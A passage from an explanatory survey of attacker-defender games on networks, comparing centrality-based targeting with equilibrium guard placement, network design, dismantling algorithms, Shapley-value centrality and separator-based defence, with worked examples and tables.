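Pirani, Taylor and Sinopoli (2019) derived the same condition using control theory in *Attack Resilient Interconnected Second Order Systems*. One of their two models describes a network of power generators that must stay synchronized. The attacker injects a disturbing signal at one node. The damage is the square of the system's H2 norm, which measures how strongly the signal disturbs the generators' frequencies, averaged over all the frequencies the signal might contain. The defender can install a local controller at one node to damp its swings. The controller's strength is its gain, k (unrelated to the k in top-k targeting).

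An attack on a node with d links does damage (d + 1)/2. Of this, d/2 comes from the disturbance to the generator's phase and 1/2 from the disturbance to its frequency. A controller at the same node divides the damage by k + 1, and a controller anywhere else has no effect on it. This is the game above with target values of (d + 1)/2 and q = 1/(k + 1). If Δ1 and Δ2 are the largest and second-largest degrees in the network, the condition q·a1 ≥ a2 becomes

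k ≤ (Δ1 − Δ2) / (Δ2 + 1)

Pirani and colleagues proved that both sides choose the node with the largest degree when this holds, and that otherwise there is no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices. They did not consider randomised choices.

For a path of three nodes, the limit on k is 1/2. Among all networks with n nodes, the star has the highest limit, (n − 2)/2. With five nodes that is 1.5, which corresponds to q = 0.4. The star's limit matches the betweenness threshold because in both games a leaf of an n-node star is worth 2/n as much as the hub. In the five-node network with a square, the largest degrees are 3 and 2 and the limit is 1/3, so "both choose b" is not an equilibrium if the controller removes more than a quarter of the damage.

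Above the limit, Pirani and colleagues turn to a Stackelberg game, in which the defender picks a node first and the attacker sees the choice. The defender still controls the node with the largest degree, and the attacker attacks the one with the second largest. As with perfect guards that the attacker can see, any other placement would leave the most valuable node open. So the defender's choice is the same on both sides of the limit, and only the attacker's reply changes. The attacker needs to know only whether k, which is the defender's private information, is above or below the limit.

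A defender who can hide the controller's position loses slightly less. With k = 1 in the five-node network, the loss is 1.5 if the attacker can see that the controller is on b. If the defender instead randomises, placing it on b 60 percent of the time and on c, d and e 13 percent of the time each, the loss falls to 1.4.

Damages from several nodes add up in this model, so it also has a case where targeting the most central nodes is sound for the defender. Suppose the attacker disturbs f ≥ 2 nodes and the defender moves first with f controllers of strength k. If there are at least 2f nodes and k is at least (f·Δ1 − 2)/2, the defender should control the f nodes with the largest degrees, and the attacker should then disturb the f remaining nodes where the damage is greatest. This requires strong controllers, since for f = 2 in the five-node network, k must be at least 2, which means cutting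 the damage at a controlled node by two thirds.

### When the distance from the guard matters

In the second model, which suits vehicles driving in formation, each node also adjusts its speed to that of its neighbours. A controller then helps the whole network, and helps nearby nodes most. If the controller is at node i and the attack at node j, the damage is

1/2 + 1/(2k) + R(i, j)/2

Here R is the effective resistance between the two nodes, meaning the resistance between them if every link were a one-ohm resistor. On a tree, R equals the distance between the nodes. When several routes connect them, R is smaller than the distance.

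In this model, the loss from an attack on a node depends on where the controller is, so no score computed for the node alone can measure that loss. There is also no pure-strategy equilibrium, however weak the controller, because the attacker always wants to be far from the controller and the defender always wants the controller at the node under attack.

If the defender moves first, its best choice is the node whose greatest resistance to any other node is smallest, which Pirani and colleagues call the effective center. On a tree, this is the ordinary center, the node whose greatest distance to any other node is smallest, and the attacker replies by attacking a node farthest from it. In the five-node network, the effective center is b, whose resistance to every other node is at most 1, while each of the other nodes has a resistance of at least 1.75 to some node. The attacker's best replies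 are a and e, the two nodes that betweenness and closeness rank lowest.

Here the node with the highest degree happens to be the right one for the defender. *Design of Attack-Resilient Consensus Dynamics*, by Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues, gives examples where it is a very poor choice. In its model, agents in a network settle on a common value by repeatedly moving towards their neighbours' values, while an attacker tries to steer them with as little energy as possible. Distance from the controller matters in the same way. If a line of nodes joins two stars, the two hubs have the highest degree and eigenvector centrality, but the best place for the controller is the middle of the line. As the line gets longer, the distance from the hubs to the best place grows without limit.

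A second example is a broom, a star with a tail. It has a hub with seven leaves and a tail of seven nodes, 15 nodes in all. A controller on the hub leaves the end of the tail seven links away. Moving it three nodes down the tail, to the centre of the tree, brings every node within four links. The attacker hits the end of the tail in both cases, but the damage that comes from distance falls from 7 to 4. Closeness also picks the hub, although it is based on distance, because it averages over all the nodes and the seven leaves outweigh the tail.

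Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues, in *A Graph-Theoretic Equilibrium Analysis of Attacker-Defender Game on Consensus Dynamics*, explain when closeness is the right measure. If the attacker hits f nodes of a tree and the defender has one controller, the defender should choose the node with the smallest total distance to its f farthest nodes. This node is the centre when f = 1 and the node with the highest closeness when f = n − 1, so the right measure depends on the expected number of attacks. On the broom, a defender who prepares for eleven attacks puts the controller on the hub, which is the wrong place if there is only one attack.

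Pirani and colleagues also studied directed networks, in which influence runs one way along each link. A node's in-degree is the number of links through which others influence it. An attack does the most damage at the node with the smallest in-degree, presumably because few neighbours pull it back. They had no exact formula for the damage in these networks, so they approximated it by 1/D for a node with in-degree D, and by 1/(D + k) if the node has a controller. Both sides then choose the node with the smallest in-degree if and only if k is no larger than the gap between the two smallest in-degrees. As before, attacking the top target must do at least as much damage, even with a controller there, as attacking the next one without a controller.

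In a check against the exact damage for a platoon of five vehicles, both sides chose vehicle 1, which has the smallest in-degree, when communication was one-way. With two-way communication, there was no equilibrium in fixed choices. A defender who moved first chose vehicle 3, in the middle, and the attacker then hit one of the two end vehicles.

### When losing any node loses everything

At the other extreme, losing any one node disables the whole network, as in a pipeline with no bypass. All nodes then have the same target value, so a1 equals a2 and the condition fails for any guard that is at all effective.

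*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) solves this game for players who decide how much force to allocate to each node. The side that allocates more force to a node wins it, and the defender wins ties. The attacker gets a prize worth A if it wins at least one node, and the defender gets a prize worth D if it wins them all. Each side's payoff falls with the force it uses, whether or not it wins.

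In every equilibrium, the attacker strikes at most one node, chosen uniformly at random, and the defender covers all the nodes or none. In the simplest equilibrium, the defender draws a random amount of force and puts that amount on every node.

A second attack is pointless. If the attacker strikes two nodes with different amounts of force, both strikes face the same defence, so the weaker one can succeed only if the stronger one does too. The weaker strike uses extra force without raising the chance of success. The defender can't leave one node open while guarding the rest, because a tiny force on the open node would bring down the whole network.

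With ten nodes, an attacker's prize of 1 and a defender's prize of 20, the attacker does nothing half the time and otherwise attacks one node chosen at random, so each node is attacked 5 percent of the time. Half of these attacks succeed. If the defender's prize is only 5, defending ten nodes is hardly worthwhile, so the defender abandons the whole network half the time, and the attacker always attacks.

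Centrality doesn't affect targeting in this game because a node with eight links and a node with one are equally good ways to win the same prize. It does matter whether another node can do the same job. Kovenock and Roberson also allow groups of redundant nodes, where the attacker has to take every node in the group. One of their examples has six critical nodes and two redundant groups of five. If the attacker strikes, each critical node is the target with probability 16 percent, and each redundant group with probability 3 percent.

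In *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015), the attacker wins by disconnecting the network, so the network's shape matters again, though only in a limited way. On a tree, losing any node other than an endpoint disconnects the network. The broom has seven such nodes, the hub with eight links and six nodes along the tail with two links each. If the attacker strikes, each of the seven is equally likely to be the target, and neither side puts any force on the endpoints. In a star, only losing the hub disconnects the network, so both sides put all their force on it.

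The attacker's choice to strike a single random node depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. Kovenock and Roberson contrast this with a 2007 result by Clark and Konrad, who used the Tullock formula. That formula gives the weaker side some chance of winning, so the attacker strikes every node, because a second attack adds another chance of success even against an equally well-defended node.

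### Choosing the network as well as the guards

So far the network has been fixed, but a defender who can design it also has some control over the gap between a1 and a2. *Secure and efficient networks* (Stupak, 2023) studies a defender who first chooses which nodes to connect, at a cost of c per link. A node's value is its number of links, so each link adds 2 to the network's total value. The attacker sees the design, and the two then play the game from the last section, with one attack and perfect guards in hidden positions.

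The table gives the results for three networks of nine nodes and one guard:

| Network | Links | Total value of the nodes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 8 | 16 | 0.98 |
| Two core nodes linked to everyone, seven others with four links each | 22 | 44 | 4.00 |
| Complete (every pair linked) | 36 | 72 | 7.11 |

Stupak proved that the star has the lowest expected loss of any connected network and the complete network the highest. The star's advantage comes from concentrating value in the hub as well as from having few links. A nine-node path has eight links, the same as a nine-node star, but its expected loss is 1.71 because seven of its nodes are equally valuable and one guard can't cover them all. In the star, the guard is on the hub 88 percent of the time.

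The star is also the least efficient design, since any two leaves have to communicate through the hub. Earlier models by Goyal and Vigier favoured a star with a protected centre, but they valued a network by its number of nodes and ignored extra links. When each link adds 2 to the network's value, a defender of nine nodes prefers the complete network to the star unless a link costs more than 1.78. With ten nodes the threshold is about 1.80. In very large networks the defender always prefers the complete network, because its total value grows with the square of the number of nodes while a single attack can destroy only the value of one node. Stupak acknowledges that this result would not hold if one successful attack could do much wider damage.

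The middle row of the table is an example of what Stupak calls a maxi-core network. With the guard split evenly between the two core nodes, an attack on either gains 8 × 1/2 = 4. The other seven nodes are each worth exactly 4, so the defender gets the value of their links without giving the attacker a better target. With one guard, this design is rarely the best. For nine nodes, it is best only when a link costs between 1.778 and 1.785, and for nineteen nodes the range is narrower. Stupak's proofs use a simplified version of the problem. A numerical search of networks with up to 20 nodes confirmed the results, but it covered every possible network only up to ten nodes.

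The star's security also depends heavily on the quality of the guard. If one attack in four gets past the guard, q·a1 is 0.25 × 8 = 2, more than the value of a leaf, so both sides always choose the hub. The expected loss rises from about 1 to 2. In the complete network, the same drop in guard quality raises the loss only from 7.11 to 7.33.

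## Attacking several nodes at once

An attacker who picks several nodes by working down a centrality ranking relies on the second premise, that the losses from those nodes add up. Years before Riehl and Cao modeled this kind of attack as a game, physicists studied it without a defender. They removed a network's most central nodes and measured how well the rest stayed connected.

### Removing nodes from an undefended network

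Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined pairs of nodes at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The other was a scale-free network, grown by adding nodes that were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Most of its nodes had few links, and a small number were hubs with very many.

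"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares removing nodes at random, to imitate breakdowns, with removing the nodes with the most links first, to imitate an attack. In a random network, both methods increased the average distance between the remaining nodes by about the same amount. In a scale-free network, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. Under attack, the scale-free network broke into small pieces after losing about 18 percent of its nodes, compared with 28 percent for the random network. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke into small pieces at about 3 percent.

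This is good evidence that hubs matter, but it is little evidence about the second premise, because removing the top-ranked nodes can do far more damage than removing random ones and still do much less than the best attack.

Holme, Kim and colleagues came closer to testing whether losses add up in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (2002). If losses do add up, a node is worth the same whether it is removed first or fiftieth, and there is no reason to revise the ranking during the attack. Holme and colleagues ranked nodes by degree and by betweenness, and ran each attack once with the original ranking and once with scores recalculated after every removal. They used a network of 2,010 physicists who had written papers together, a map of 2,210 computer networks on the Internet, and four types of artificial network with 1,500 nodes each.

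Recalculating centrality after each removal usually did more damage than following the original ranking. With the original ranking, the attacker wasted removals on nodes that had been important in the intact network but were already cut off from its main part. The difference was largest for betweenness. In the scale-free network, the betweenness attack did the most damage of the four when recalculated and the least when not. Betweenness depends on paths across the whole network, so each removal changes betweenness more than degree.

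The one exception was a small-world network, where nearly all links are between close neighbours on a ring and a few are long shortcuts. Once about a quarter of its nodes were gone, recalculated degree did the least damage of the four attacks. No node in such a network has many more links than the others, so degree is a poor guide to which nodes keep it connected.

A later comparison, *Efficiency of attack strategies on complex model and real-world networks* (2013), also found that recalculation helps. Betweenness was the most effective ranking on almost all the real networks it tested, but on some networks the strategies' order of effectiveness changed partway through the attack, so the best ranking can depend on how many nodes the attacker intends to remove.

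### Dismantling algorithms

Later researchers stopped ranking nodes and looked for the smallest set whose removal breaks a network into small pieces, which is called the network dismantling problem. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on how small the pieces should be.

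The practical algorithms are approximations, and many of them aim to destroy loops, because a network without loops is easy to cut up. CoreHD, one of the simplest, works as follows:

1. Strip away every node with a single link, and repeat until every node left has at least two links. What remains is the 2-core, which contains all the loops.
2. Remove the node with the highest degree within the 2-core, then strip again. Continue until no loops are left.
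3. Cut the remaining trees into small pieces.
4. Put back any removed node whose return does not reconnect the network too much.

CoreHD still uses degree, but it counts only the links that matter for loops, updates the count after each removal, and corrects mistakes at the end. BPD, a related but slower method, estimates which nodes belong to a small loop-breaking set by passing messages between neighbours. FINDER chooses the next node to remove with a neural network trained by trial and error on artificial networks.

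*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, tested 30 methods, 12 of them learned, on 185 networks ranging from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. The table gives the median share of nodes each method had to remove before the largest remaining piece held at most a tenth of the original nodes.

| Method | Share of nodes removed | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 77.3% | 100% |
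| Betweenness, original ranking | 23.4% | 87% |
| Degree, original ranking | 20.0% | 100% |
| Degree, recalculated | 16.1% | 100% |
| FINDER (learned) | 15.3% | 100% |
| Stable-AGDM with nodes put back (learned) | 11.4% | 91% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 100% |
| BPD | 10.7% | 98% |
| Betweenness, recalculated | 10.3% | 67% |

Ranking nodes once by degree or betweenness removes about twice as many nodes as the best algorithms. Recalculating the ranking closes part of that gap for degree and all of it for betweenness. Betweenness does worse than degree without recalculation and better with it, as in the scale-free network that Holme and colleagues studied.

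The last row overstates the performance of recalculated betweenness, because each median covers only the networks that a method completed, and recalculated betweenness completed none with more than 100,000 nodes. On networks with fewer than 10,000 nodes, however, it ranked slightly ahead of BPD even with its failures counted. So betweenness is a good guide to the next node to remove, but it is a mistake to use one initial ranking for the whole attack.

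The learned methods have not outperformed the others. Of these, only FINDER completed every network, and it did little better than recalculated degree. LLM4CN, another learned method, uses a language model to write and improve a scoring program for each network. It took a median of 4,676 seconds, compared with less than two seconds for CoreHD and BPD, and removed 19.5 percent of the nodes, about the same as the original degree ranking.

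Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, ran a smaller comparison that includes eigenvector centrality. Their artificial networks had 800 nodes with about eight links each, and the attack had to meet a stricter target of leaving no piece with more than 1 percent of the nodes. None of the centrality rankings in this table was recalculated during the attack.

| Method | Scale-free | Random | Small-world |
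|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 93.1% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| Eigenvector | 81.0% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| Degree | 47.6% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Betweenness | 49.7% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Collective influence | 37.9% | 55.1% | 60.3% |

A node's collective influence is its degree minus one, multiplied by the sum of (degree minus one) over all nodes a fixed distance away (one link in this table). The algorithm updates the scores as it removes nodes.

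In the small-world network, an attacker would do better to choose nodes at random than by eigenvector centrality. Hu and colleagues explain that targeting by eigenvector centrality focuses the attack on the densest part of the network and leaves the rest intact. The top-ranked nodes tend to be clustered together, and removing each one does little further damage once the others are gone.

### Why the k best nodes are not the best k

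To measure overlap, we need a score for a set of nodes. Everett and Borgatti extended centrality from individuals to groups in *The centrality of groups and classes* (1999). They also measured how much of a group's score comes from only a few members. *A Survey on Optimization Studies of Group Centrality Metrics* (2024) describes a defensive use of such scores. Researchers looked for the groups with the highest betweenness in a service provider's network to decide where to put intrusion detection devices.

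Riehl and Cao define the betweenness of a set as the share of shortest paths that contain at least one of its members. In the five-node network with a square, the set {a, b} scores 0.75, no more than b alone, since a's paths all run through b. Here are some of the ten possible pairs:

| Pair | Sum of the two scores | Score of the set | Share of pairs of nodes disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, e | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
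| b, c | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| c, d | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| a, b | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| c, e | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Top-k targeting with k = 2 chooses b and either c or d, for a score of 0.90. The best pair is b and e, although e ranks only fourth, because every shortest path that avoids b includes e. No other pair covers every shortest path, because each link is the shortest path between its two ends and {b, e} is the only pair that includes at least one end of every link.

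Recalculating the scores after removing b solves the problem in this example. Node a is then isolated and the other three nodes form a line with e in the middle, so e moves from fourth place to first.

Always taking the best next node fails on the network of two five-node cliques joined by the go-between x. Let u and v be x's two neighbours. Removing x disconnects 35 of the 55 pairs of nodes, while removing either u or v disconnects 34, so x is the best single target. After x is removed, two separate cliques remain, and a second removal brings the total to only 39. Removing u and v instead disconnects 43 pairs and also isolates x. The best pair excludes x, so an attacker who starts with x never finds it.

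The same thing happens in games like that of Ballester and colleagues, where removing a player changes how much effort the others make. *Structural Interventions in Networks* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 6 are the best to remove individually, but the best pair to remove is 2 and 7. Players 1 and 6 have stronger connections to each other than 2 and 7 do, so their effects overlap more. Finding the best group is NP-hard in this model as well.

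An attacker who repeatedly picks the best next node may do less damage than one who picks the best set of nodes, and how much less depends on how damage is defined. If damage is the share of the original shortest paths that pass through the removed nodes, overlap can only reduce what each new node adds, so a standard result guarantees that picking one node at a time achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible total. In the two-clique network it achieves 39/43, or 91 percent.

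Hu and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not apply to dismantling, where removing a node can do more damage after others are gone. In the five-node network, for example, removing either c or d disconnects four of the ten pairs, but removing both disconnects nine. The individual scores overstate the loss from removing a and b together and understate the loss from removing c and d, which back each other up. An attacker who considered each removal separately would see no reason to prefer c and d to a and e.

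In Borgatti's key-player problem, the best set of nodes depends on the purpose. The goal may be to find the nodes whose removal would most fragment the network, or the best nodes from which to start spreading something, such as information or a change in behaviour. These goals can lead to very different sets, and Borgatti proposed new measures for each that apply to the set as a whole.

If b and e are chosen in the five-node network, everyone else is a direct contact of at least one of them. The same is true of a and e, the two nodes with the lowest betweenness, because a is linked to b, and e is linked to c and d. Choosing c and d, which tie for second-highest betweenness, leaves out a. The pair a and e is as good as any for spreading a message but a poor choice for disrupting the network, because removing it disconnects only 70 percent of pairs.

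### Sharing the credit: the Shapley value

Another response is to keep one score per node but build the overlaps into it. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides what a group achieves among its members. Suppose that nodes join a group one at a time, in random order. A node's Shapley value is the average amount that it adds to the group's value when it joins:

Shapley value of i = sum, over all sets C that do not include i, of |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · (value of C with i − value of C)

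The fraction with the factorials is the probability that the members of C, and nobody else, have joined before i.

Waniek and colleagues describe several centrality measures of this type. In the degree-based version, a group's value is the number of nodes that are in it or linked to one of its members. A node with d links starts to count as soon as it or any of its d neighbours joins the group. Each of these d + 1 nodes is equally likely to join first, so each gets 1/(d + 1) of the credit. Node i's Shapley value is therefore the sum of 1/(d + 1) over i and its neighbours.

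For the five-node network this gives:

- b: 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.42
- e: 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.00
- c and d: 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.92 each
- a: 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75

Ordinary degree gives c, d and e the same score. The Shapley version puts e ahead, because c and d share with more nodes the credit for reaching b. Its top two are b and e, the best pair.

That was partly luck. If a group's value is its share of shortest paths, as in Riehl and Cao's set score, the same reasoning splits the credit for each path equally among the nodes on it. The Shapley values are then 0.29 for b, 0.20 for c and d, 0.18 for e and 0.14 for a, so the top two are again b and c (or d). These values add up to 1, the value of all five nodes together, whereas the original scores add up to 2.60. But a Shapley value averages a node's contribution over every group it might join, and an attacker needs to know the node's contribution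 to one particular group.

*Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks* (2013), by Lindelauf and colleagues, uses the Shapley value to identify key members of Jemaah Islamiyah and al-Qaeda. The approach can account for what each person contributes to the group as well as who communicates with whom. An earlier version of the paper, *Game Theoretic Centrality Analysis of Terrorist Networks*, gives financial means as an example of such a contribution. Rankings by degree or betweenness cannot include this information. According to *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* (2013), the method gave substantially better results than the standard centrality measures.

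The main obstacle is computation. The al-Qaeda analysis covered only the 19 hijackers of September 11, but even they can form 524,288 groups, counting the empty one, and each additional person doubles that number. *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows with the number of connected groups, which can be far smaller than the total. In *A new approximation method for the Shapley value*, van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2018) estimated the values for a larger network around the same attack.

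### Several attacks against several guards

When the game includes the defender again, the overlap between nodes matters to both sides. The loss is now the score of the set of nodes that the attacker hits and the defender leaves unguarded. Riehl and Cao's algorithm for a single attack no longer works, and a small example shows why.

Suppose the attacker hits two nodes of the five-node network at the same time, and the defender has one perfect guard in a hidden position. If the guard is on one of the two nodes, only the other falls, and the loss is that node's own score. Solving the game gives an expected loss of 0.72. The defender guards b 47 percent of the time, c and d 22 percent each, e 8 percent, and never guards a. The attacker uses only three of the ten pairs:

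| Pair attacked | Score of the set | Chance that the attacker chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| c, d | 0.90 | 42.5% |
| b, e | 1.00 | 30.9% |
| a, e | 0.75 | 26.5% |
| b, c | 0.90 | 0 |
| b, d | 0.90 | 0 |

The single-attack algorithm sorts nodes by score and depends on higher scores entering the support first. This order can fail when the attacker chooses pairs. Here {b, c} has a much higher set score than {a, e}, but the attacker never chooses {b, c}. Its expected gain is 0.68, because the guard is on b nearly half the time and c alone is worth only 0.50. The expected gain from {a, e} is 0.72, because the guard is almost never on either node.

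The defender also has to choose which nodes to guard together, which did not matter against a single attack. For example, a defender with two guards could protect {c, d} half the time and {b, e} the other half, or {c, e} half the time and {b, d} the other half. Both plans guard each of the four nodes half the time, but if the attacker hits b and e, the expected loss is 0.50 under the first plan and 0.60 under the second.

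Linear programming can still solve the game if the table of losses is small enough. But with five attacks and five guards on a network of fifty nodes, the table has about 4.5 trillion cells.

Riehl and Cao expected that only a few of these sets would play a part in the equilibrium of most practical networks. Their approximation looks for the promising ones by treating a simultaneous attack as if it came one node at a time:

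1. Solve the single-attack game and keep every node in the support. This step uses one guard more than the defender really has, which tends to let more nodes in.
2. For each node kept, delete it, recalculate the centrality scores of the rest, and solve the single-attack game again with one guard fewer. The new support shows which nodes are worth hitting next.
3. Add each of these nodes to the one deleted, to make sets of two. Repeat until the sets are as large as the planned attack.
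4. Let both players choose only from these sets, adjusted in size if the defender has more or fewer guards than there are attacks, and solve this smaller game by linear programming.

Step 2 uses the recalculation of Holme and colleagues but follows every node in the support, not just the top one. In the two-clique network with two attacks and one guard, the first round therefore keeps x, u and v, and the second pairs u with v, so the candidates include the set that a step-by-step attacker misses. On the five-node network, the method keeps all ten pairs, so it saves no work.

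Riehl and Cao tested the method on data from a wireless mesh network at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with as many attacks as guards. They compared it with always guarding the nodes with the highest betweenness and with solving the game for a random 20 percent of the possible sets. In every case the attacker chose the best response to the defender's plan.

| Attacks and guards | Equilibrium | Sequential approximation | Random 20% of sets | Always guard the top nodes |
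|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.193 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.279 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.349 | 0.539 |

The approximation matched the equilibrium to three decimal places. Always guarding the top nodes raised the loss by 36 percent with one attack, 47 percent with two and 58 percent with three. With several attacks, the attacker can pick the best combination of unguarded nodes. In the approximate plan for three guards, the best-protected node has a guard only 59 percent of the time.

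The loss rises down every column, so adding a guard for each extra attack does not keep it constant. At equilibrium, however, the loss grows more slowly than the number of attacks, with three attacks doing twice the damage of one.

The mesh network has only ten nodes, and so only 120 sets of three, which makes the exact solution easy to find. Riehl and Cao therefore also tested two attacks against two guards on random networks of 10 to 30 nodes, made by scattering points in a square and linking those close together. The approximation stayed close to the exact loss, and its running time grew much less than the exact method's. However, they could not derive a general limit on the error, and nobody can check the approximation against the exact answer on networks large enough to need it.

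## Nodes whose loss splits the network

Riehl and Cao assume the first premise, because their model sets the loss from a node equal to its centrality score. Testing the premise requires a separate definition of the loss. *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) defines the loss by what stays connected, which suits railways, pipelines and airline routes.

Their game has two stages. The defender first chooses which nodes to guard, at a cost of cD each. The attacker sees the guards and then removes any of the unguarded nodes, at a cost of cA each. Guards are perfect. What remains falls into connected pieces, a piece of x nodes is worth f(x), and the value of the network, Φ, is the sum over the pieces. The payoffs are:

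- defender: Φ − cD · (number of nodes guarded)
- attacker: −Φ − cA · (number of nodes attacked)

The function f is convex, meaning that each extra node adds more to a piece's value than the one before. The examples below use f(x) = x², following Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its size. A connected network of ten nodes is worth 100, while two separate pieces of five nodes are together worth 50.

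The network of two five-node cliques joined by the go-between x has 11 nodes, so it is worth 121 when intact:

| Node removed | Sizes of the pieces left | Loss | Betweenness, ends left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 and 5 | 71 | 25 |
| a neighbour of x | 4 and 6 | 69 | 24 |
| any other node | 10 | 21 | 0 |

Betweenness ranks the nodes correctly. Degree, eigenvector and Katz–Bonacich centrality rank x last, but a single attacker who follows them loses little, because the node they rank first is a neighbour of x. The measures do much worse when the game includes guards.

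### When to guard the hub of a star

Dziubiński and Goyal start with a star of four nodes, a hub and three leaves. The intact star is worth 16. Removing the hub leaves three single nodes worth 3 in total, and removing a leaf leaves a piece worth 9. If a guard costs 3.5, the outcome depends on the cost of an attack as follows:

| Cost of an attack | Defender guards | Attacker removes | Defender's payoff |
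|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | all four nodes | nothing | 2 |
| 1 to 5 | nothing | the hub | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | the hub | one leaf | 5.5 |
| 7 to 13 | the hub | nothing | 12.5 |
| above 13 | nothing | nothing | 16 |

The hub ranks first on every centrality measure, yet the defender guards only the hub just when an attack costs between 5 and 13. Suppose an attack costs 4. If the hub is guarded, the attacker removes two leaves, because the first removal destroys 7 units of value and the second destroys 5, while a third would destroy only 3. The defender keeps a piece worth 4 but pays 3.5 for the guard, which leaves a net of 0.5. If the hub is unguarded, the defender keeps 3 and pays nothing.

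Higher attack costs can help the attacker. When an attack costs 0.9, the defender guards everything and the attacker's payoff is −16. When it costs 2, the defender leaves the hub unguarded and the attacker's payoff rises to −5.

### Separators and transversals

The general solution uses two ideas from graph theory, separators and essential separators. A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network into more pieces. Some of its nodes may not add to the split. In the five-node network of earlier sections, where a hangs from b and b, c, e and d form a square, removing b and c leaves two pieces, but so does removing b alone. A separator is essential if leaving out any of its nodes would produce fewer pieces. Equivalently, each of its nodes has neighbours in at least two of the pieces left behind. The five-node network has three essential separators: {b}, {c, d} and {b, e}.

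A reducing attack removes nodes, such as the leaves of a star network, without splitting anything. Dziubiński and Goyal proved that every attack consists of an essential separator followed by a reducing attack on the remaining network, though either part may be empty.

A transversal of a list of separators is a set of nodes that contains at least one node from each, so guarding the whole set blocks every separator. Both {b, c} and {b, d} are transversals of the three separators above.

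An attacker will use a separator X only if it is worth the cost, that is, if

Φ(whole network) − Φ(network without X) ≥ cA · (number of nodes in X)

Let W be the list of essential separators that pass this test. The solution depends on whether cA is above or below f(n) − f(n − 1), the drop in value when the network loses one of its n nodes and the rest stay connected.

If cA is above this threshold, reducing attacks are never worthwhile. The attacker hits a single separator in W that no guard blocks, or does nothing if the guards form a transversal of W. The defender may block only some of the separators in W, using as few guards as possible and never more than the size of the smallest transversal of W.

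If cA is below the line, the attacker may add a reducing attack. The defender's optimal choice is then either to guard every node or to guard a set in which each guard is needed to block at least one separator. This follows from the convexity of f. If guarding a node is worthwhile just to keep its piece one node larger, guarding the next node adds even more value at the same cost, so the defender keeps going until the whole network is guarded.

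For the five-node network, the threshold is 25 − 16 = 9. If an attack costs 9.5 and a guard costs 6, all three separators are worth attacking.

| Nodes guarded | Attacker's best reply | Value left | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | remove b | 10 | 10 |
| b | remove c and d | 5 | −1 |
| b and c | nothing | 25 | 13 |
| all five | nothing | 25 | −5 |

Guarding b, the top node on every measure, is worse than guarding nothing, even if the guard is free, because it pushes the attacker towards c and d, whose joint removal does more damage. Guarding b helps only if the defender also guards c or d. If guards cost more than 7.5 each, the defender should buy none.

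Defence is also all-or-nothing in the two-clique network. Suppose an attack costs 30 and a guard costs 20. Removing x or either of its neighbours is worthwhile for the attacker, so the only useful defence is to guard all three, which gives the defender 121 − 60 = 61. With no guards, the attacker removes x and the defender gets 50. With a guard on x alone, the attacker removes a neighbour of x and the defender gets 32. A defender who buys three guards and places them by degree covers the two neighbours of x and an ordinary clique node. The attacker then removes x, and the defender gets −10.

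Targeting by centrality can also use too many guards. Suppose three hubs are linked to each other and to all of nine other nodes, which have no other links. The three hubs tie for first place on every measure, so top-k guarding would cover all three. But the only essential separator is the set of all three hubs, so one guard on any of them keeps the network connected. If attacking a node costs 30, that guard deters every attack and the other two add nothing, because removing an unguarded node destroys at most 23. With no guards, the attacker would remove all three hubs and cut the network's value from 144 to 9.

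In a tree, a set of nodes is an essential separator exactly when every node in it has at least two links and no two are neighbours. The broom with a hub, seven leaves and a tail of seven nodes has 33 essential separators. Blocking all of them takes a guard on each of the seven nodes with at least two links.

### A node that wins on every measure and does not matter

In these examples at least one centrality measure was some help. Dziubiński and Goyal also give a network in which they all point to the wrong node:

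| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Katz–Bonacich (discount 0.1) | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 42.5 | 0.68 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 37.5 | 0.62 | 1.82 | 0.30 |

Node 1 also ranks first with a discount of 0.01 or 0.237, and on intercentrality, the score Ballester and colleagues devised for choosing whom to remove. But if attacks and guards cost 50 each, the attacker targets node 2, and the defender does best by placing a single guard there. That guard deters every attack, so removing node 1 must destroy less than an attack costs, despite the node's links.

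Degree and eigenvector centrality fail to identify these nodes because they favor nodes with many links in dense areas, where the others can stay connected if any one is removed. Betweenness comes closer, but it counts every shortest path through a node, even when a slightly longer route could replace it. The loss in this game depends only on the pairs left with no route and the number of nodes removed. With f(x) = x², it is twice the number of pairs that lose their connection, plus one for each node removed.

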